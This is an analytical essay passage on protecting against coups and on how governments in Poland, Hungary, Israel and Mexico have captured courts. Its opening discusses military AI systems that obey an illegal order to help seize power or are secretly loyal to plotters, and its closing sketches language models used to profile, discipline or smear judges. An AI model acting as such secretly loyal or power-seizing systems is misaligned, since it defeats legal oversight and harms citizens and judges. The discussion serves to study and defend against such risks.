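A plotter would not have to deceive the major and her troops if machines replaced them. Forethought describes a scenario in which a country facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robots that can replace human soldiers. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. In some situations the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order that helps the head of state seize power. Davidson says in the interview that it may already be legal to program such robots to follow only the commander-in-chief.

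Yoon would have had a much better chance with troops like that, because they would have had no reason to wait at a bridge. But the scenario depends on AI and robots far more capable than today's. The first systems to replace soldiers will probably take over particular jobs, such as flying drones, though even that would leave fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order.

Forethought proposes training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and having independent testers try to make them break those rules. It also recommends that armed forces buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Refusal by a machine has some advantages over refusal by a soldier, because a machine can't be threatened with the loss of a pension, and testers can try thousands of unlawful orders on it before anyone deploys it.

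One objection is that a machine, like the major, needs the facts to recognize an unlawful order. If a plotter controls the machine's maps, sensor data and intelligence reports, the machine may close the roads around parliament because the data falsely show a bomb. Commanders have the opposite worry, that a machine will refuse a lawful order in battle. An enemy who knew the machine's rules might trigger refusals, for example by making a missile site look like a hospital.

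The law may also be too weak a standard. A president who controls the legislature can make an abusive order legal. A machine that follows only the law would then carry it out, while some soldiers would still refuse out of conscience. But if the machine were given a conscience of its own, its developer would be choosing the moral limits on an elected government's army.

Anyone who can retrain the machines can also remove their refusals, and one update could change every unit overnight. Officers in Seoul hesitated for different reasons, and nobody could have removed all their hesitation at once. Requiring more than one institution to approve such updates would make a secret change harder, but it would also slow repairs in wartime.

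Even if military AI systems refuse unlawful orders, that may not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson points out that a coup could succeed if 10% of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. Systems that only refuse unlawful orders would be among the 90%. Stopping the coup would require systems that defend the legal government, but a system that decides for itself which government is legal could be as dangerous as the plotters. An army could avoid giving AI systems that decision by keeping enough human troops near the capital to protect parliament and the courts.

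## Protecting courts from capture by governments

An officer who obeys a disputed order while the courts decide relies on judges being free to rule against the government. A government that can replace or punish those judges doesn't need to persuade them. Constitutions and laws protect judges from this, but a determined majority can change most of these protections or take over the bodies that apply them.

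### How each protection can fail

| Protection | Purpose | How a government can turn it against judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Judges stay until a fixed age or the end of a term | Lower the retirement age so that older judges leave at once |
| Pay | Nobody can cut a judge's salary over a ruling | Let pay fall behind prices, then offer a rise in return for concessions |
| Appointment | An independent council picks judges on merit | Change who chooses the council |
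| Discipline | Courts can remove judges who take bribes or neglect their work | Treat an unwelcome ruling as misconduct |
| Budget | Courts can pay for staff and buildings | Starve the courts that cause trouble |
| Court presidents | A senior judge runs each court | Install allies who decide on colleagues' workloads, transfers and promotions |

Governments can have honest reasons for some of these changes. A government that only wants younger judges can apply a lower retirement age to future appointments, without removing any sitting judges.

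### Poland from 2015 to 2023

In October 2015 Poland's outgoing parliament elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, the 15-member court that can strike down laws. It overreached, because two of the seats would not fall vacant until the next parliament's term had begun. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won the election and chose five judges of its own, whom Duda swore in. The Tribunal held that three of the original five had been validly elected, but the government ignored the ruling and refused to publish some later ones. By the end of 2016 the Tribunal had a president friendly to the government.

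In 2017 a new Polish law gave the justice minister six months to dismiss court presidents without giving reasons, and he replaced about 150 presidents and vice-presidents. Parliament also took over from judges the power to choose the 15 judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates new judges. According to Verfassungsblog (2018), the government had already captured the Constitutional Tribunal, the council and the court presidents when it turned to the Supreme Court that July.

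Poland's ruling party, PiS, lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which affected more than a third of them. One was the chief justice, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. She kept coming to work. In October 2018 the EU Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change, and parliament soon reinstated the judges.

The government had more success with discipline. A new Disciplinary Chamber, staffed through the remade council, could suspend judges and cut their pay. In February 2020 it suspended Paweł Juszczyszyn, who had ordered parliament to hand over the lists of judges supporting candidates for the council. A law passed two months earlier made it an offence for judges to question one another's appointments.

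The EU court ruled in July 2021 that the chamber was not independent. In October it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until the chamber stopped work, and the fines came to more than €500 million before they ended in 2023. Poland replaced the chamber in 2022, but many judges on its successor came through the same council (Harper, 2026, *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*). The retirement case suggests that an outside court helps most when it acts within months, while the former judges are still available to return.

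### Why repair has been so hard

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, promising to undo these changes. Two months later the European Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, based on a reform plan that largely depended on new laws. The coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, as Portfolio's *Patthelyzet az alkotmánybíróságon* (2026) notes, and Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, is allied with PiS.

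About 3,000 judges, including Supreme Court judges and people in their first job, got their posts through the remade council, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). The vetoed bill, which parliament passed in October 2026, would have declared their posts vacant and held new competitions. Those who had been judges before would have returned to their old posts, though they could have been assigned to their current courts in the meantime. The bill would have let litigants reopen cases only in limited circumstances, according to TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową*.

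Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 30 November. He argued that the constitution makes judges irremovable and that an ordinary law can't undo their appointments as a group. PiS broke that principle in 2018. The government can answer that tenure protects only validly appointed judges, and that Polish and European courts found the council dependent on politicians. Reviewing each judge separately would be fairer but slow. The European Court of Human Rights has resumed more than 1,600 Polish cases, according to Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026).

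Nawrocki had vetoed a law in February that would have let judges once again elect their members of the council, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026). So in May the coalition filled the council under the existing system. Parliament chose 15 judges, 13 of them nominated by coalition parties. Assemblies of judges had backed those 13 beforehand, which makes the new council more representative of the profession, but the next majority could skip that step.

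Poland's parliament elected eight judges to the Constitutional Tribunal in 2026, but President Karol Nawrocki swore in only three. When he had sworn in the first two, his chief of staff said that only two vacancies had arisen since Nawrocki took office, according to Notes From Poland's *President swears in Poland's first new constitutional court judges for four years* (2026). The other five took their oaths in parliament. The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, refused to let them hear cases and defied a European Court of Human Rights order to admit the first four of them. In October the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts, said that Poland's president had to accept the oaths and that judges could swear them without him if he refused (UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki*).

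On 30 October some of the new judges entered the building amid protests. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, declared herself acting head and suspended Święczkowski for a month, according to Jaraczewski, *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (2026). The Supreme Court lifted the suspension, but Korwin-Piotrowska said its decision had no effect (RMF24, *Sądne dni dla Święczkowskiego i Sochańskiego. Wyznaczono daty*, 2026). On 26 November a panel of three Tribunal judges suspended Święczkowski for 12 months for keeping out the five.

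Two of those three judges were among the five he had kept out. RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* reports that Maciej Berek, another of the five and a former minister in Tusk's government, rejected the request to remove the two from the case. The new judges have a strong claim to their seats, given what Strasbourg and the Venice Commission said, but that doesn't make them impartial about the man who excluded them. Their defenders can reply that waiting would have rewarded him, and that few judges without a stake in the dispute remained.

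### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. It enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled the new seats. It also lowered the retirement age for judges across the country from 70 to 62, which forced out nearly a tenth of them within a year. The EU court ruled in November 2012 that this was age discrimination. By then others held many of the senior posts, and judges who won their jobs back often couldn't return as heads of courts.

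The government also ended the term of the chief justice, András Baka, more than three years early. The Strasbourg court linked his removal to his criticism of the judicial reforms, according to AP (2026), but its 2014 ruling did not return him to his post. A new National Judicial Office took over court administration. Its first head, Tünde Handó, was married to a Fidesz politician who had helped write the new constitution. She could appoint most court presidents and cancel a competition for a judge's post if she disliked the result.

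The government responded faster to the withholding of funds than to these rulings. In December 2022 the European Commission held back about €22 billion from Hungary, partly over judicial independence. Within five months Hungary passed a law giving more power to the National Judicial Council, a body of judges elected by their peers that supervises the Office. The Commission made €10.2 billion available in December 2023, a day before a summit at which it needed Orbán not to block accession talks with Ukraine. Critics suspected that it released the money in exchange for his cooperation. The government could still use judges' pay as leverage. In late 2024 it offered judges a rise tied to further reforms, and hundreds of them protested in Budapest the following February.

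Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election by a landslide and now has its own two-thirds majority. Magyar told officials appointed under Orbán to resign by 31 May or be removed by constitutional amendment (444.hu's *Márványlapok az elnöki fürdőben, bírói klub, a bírák számára elengedhetetlen bárpulttal* (2026)). They included András Varga Zs., president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. Varga's term runs until January 2030, and the Constitutional Court's president called the demands political pressure, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Péterfalvi Attila* (2026).

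In July parliament amended the constitution to remove the head of state, Tamás Sulyok, who called the change a serious violation of the separation of powers. Qazinform's *Hungarian parliament votes to remove president as sweeping constitutional reform begins* reports that the amendment also changed how senior judicial officials are appointed and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. If the rule applies to judges already in office, it works as Fidesz's rule did, even though 70 is a normal retirement age. In August parliament elected Baka to replace Sulyok.

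In early December, while Varga was still in office, six members of the National Judicial Council asked Baka to seek his removal. They made 13 complaints, according to Haász (2026), in *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András*. Three judges whom Varga had promoted resigned after it emerged that he had appointed them without a competition (Czinkóczi (2026), in *Lemondtak Varga Zs. András emberei a Kúrián*). Tisza has enough votes for the two-thirds majority needed to remove him. Even so, the judges' request gives Varga specific charges to answer, which an amendment ending his term would not.

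Magyar can repair Hungary's courts much faster than Tusk can repair Poland's, but his two-thirds majority also gives Hungary little protection against him.

### Protesters in Israel and ballots in Mexico

Israel has no single written constitution, yet its courts resisted capture for longer. In January 2023 the government proposed taking control of judicial appointments and letting parliament override rulings. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, army reservists threatened to stop volunteering, and a general strike in March made Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu pause the plan. In July parliament passed one part of it, a law to stop courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court overturned that law by eight votes to seven. In March 2025 parliament passed a law giving politicians more influence over judicial appointments, which takes effect after the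 next election.

Mexico reformed its courts by introducing elections for judges. On 1 June 2025, voters filled more than 2,600 federal and state judicial posts, including all nine seats on the Supreme Court. Supporters argued that the old judiciary was corrupt and nepotistic. However, turnout was about 13%, and the ruling party, Morena, controlled two of the three branches of government that screened federal candidates. All nine Supreme Court winners were on lists of recommended candidates that circulated before the vote. The reform also created an elected disciplinary tribunal whose decisions judges can't appeal.

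Because the public now chooses the judges here, the AI persuasion experiments on members of the public are more relevant than they are to most courts. Voters who don't recognise any of the candidates' names may be easy to sway, though no experiment seems to have tested AI persuasion in a judicial election.

### Do written guarantees predict independence?

Constitutional guarantees of judicial independence only weakly predict how courts behave. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, James Melton and Tom Ginsburg (2014) compared constitutions from most of the world over several decades with estimates of how independent the courts were in practice. Of six kinds of guarantee, only rules that protect both the selection and the removal of judges were associated with greater independence. The link was clearest where the executive faced few other checks.

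In *Judicial Independence in the EU* (2020), Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found that member states with stronger legal guarantees of judicial independence tended to have less independent courts in practice. The guarantees probably didn't cause this. Gutmann and Voigt suggest that countries where people trust one another and their institutions had less need to write the guarantees down.

Japan illustrates how a government can influence judges while respecting their tenure and pay. *Measuring Judicial Independence* (2003), by Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen, traced judges' careers and found that those who had ruled against the governing party on sensitive questions, such as a ban on door-to-door canvassing, later got worse postings. Other scholars reply that senior judges, not politicians, control these postings.

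Political competition can protect courts, because a party that expects to lose power will want fair judges once it is out of office. But a government that fears a narrow defeat also has more to gain from controlling the courts. Aylin Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, found that competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent ones in developing democracies.

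Courts' independence also depends on public support. Tom Clark (2009) found that the US Supreme Court struck down fewer federal laws after members of Congress introduced more bills to weaken it, although such bills rarely pass. He argues that the justices treat the bills as a sign of falling public support. The evidence on judges' associations comes mostly from single countries. In Poland, the association Iustitia publicised disciplinary cases and helped bring thousands of people onto the streets in January 2020, and individual judges kept sending questions to the EU court. These efforts didn't stop the government, but they led to many of the rulings that its successor now relies on.

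### The smear campaign exposed in 2019

In August 2019 the Polish news site Onet published messages between Deputy Justice Minister Łukasz Piebiak and a woman who called herself "Little Emi" online. According to Onet, she spread damaging stories about judges who opposed the government, and Piebiak encouraged her and helped her get material. One target was Krystian Markiewicz, then president of the judges' association Iustitia. She prepared an anonymous letter about his private life to send to the association's branches and to his home. Piebiak resigned but denied wrongdoing.

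Some judges were also involved. OKO.press' *Nawrocki trzyma w zamrażarce 35 awansów od neo-KRS* describes a WhatsApp group of judges around Piebiak and a Signal group called "small sabotage" that included him and Little Emi. The remade council later nominated Piebiak to the country's highest administrative court, but no president has appointed him in the five years since. Markiewicz is now one of the disputed Tribunal judges and sat on the panel that suspended Święczkowski.

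The published messages document contact between a senior official and someone running a smear campaign, but they don't establish that the campaign changed any ruling. The campaign also didn't need AI. A language model could have written the letter, but the damaging part was the personal information. The public learned of the campaign because Little Emi gave the messages to journalists. If software did her job, such a disclosure would be less likely, although the software's logs might survive.

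### What AI could add to existing leverage

Software can already forecast rulings to some extent. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a program that correctly predicted about 72% of individual US Supreme Court justices' votes over two centuries, using only information available before each decision. That was only about five percentage points better than a simple baseline. Some Chinese courts have used software that compares a judge's draft ruling with past ones and alerts supervisors if the draft differs too much. The official aim is consistency, but the alert could also identify a judge who is about to rule against the government.

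There is no public evidence that the Polish or Hungarian government used AI to identify judges likely to resist it, so the following is conjecture. A justice ministry could use a language model to read every ruling in the country and rank judges by how likely they are to resist the government. A minister who controls court presidents could then move the most independent judges away from political cases before such a case arrives, without punishing anyone for a ruling. Poland's minister had this power in 2017, but would have needed many people to read the rulings.

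A model could also search judges' records for pretexts to discipline them. Most busy judges have missed a deadline or misapplied a procedural rule at some point. A disciplinary officer with a list of every judge's mistakes could prosecute only the judges the government dislikes, and each charge would be true. Models could also make smears easier to produce, with a different story about a judge for her colleagues, her neighbours and her children's school.

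In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. The ban stops companies from selling profiles of judges, but it also stops researchers from checking whether judges tend to favour the government that appointed them. A ministry willing to break the law could still analyse the rulings in secret.

A narrower safeguard would make the disciplinary officer disclose how the authorities treated other judges who made the same mistake. If 400 judges missed similar deadlines and only the one who had ruled against the government faced charges, her lawyers could use the ministry's own data to show that it had singled her out. They would still need an independent court to hear the argument.
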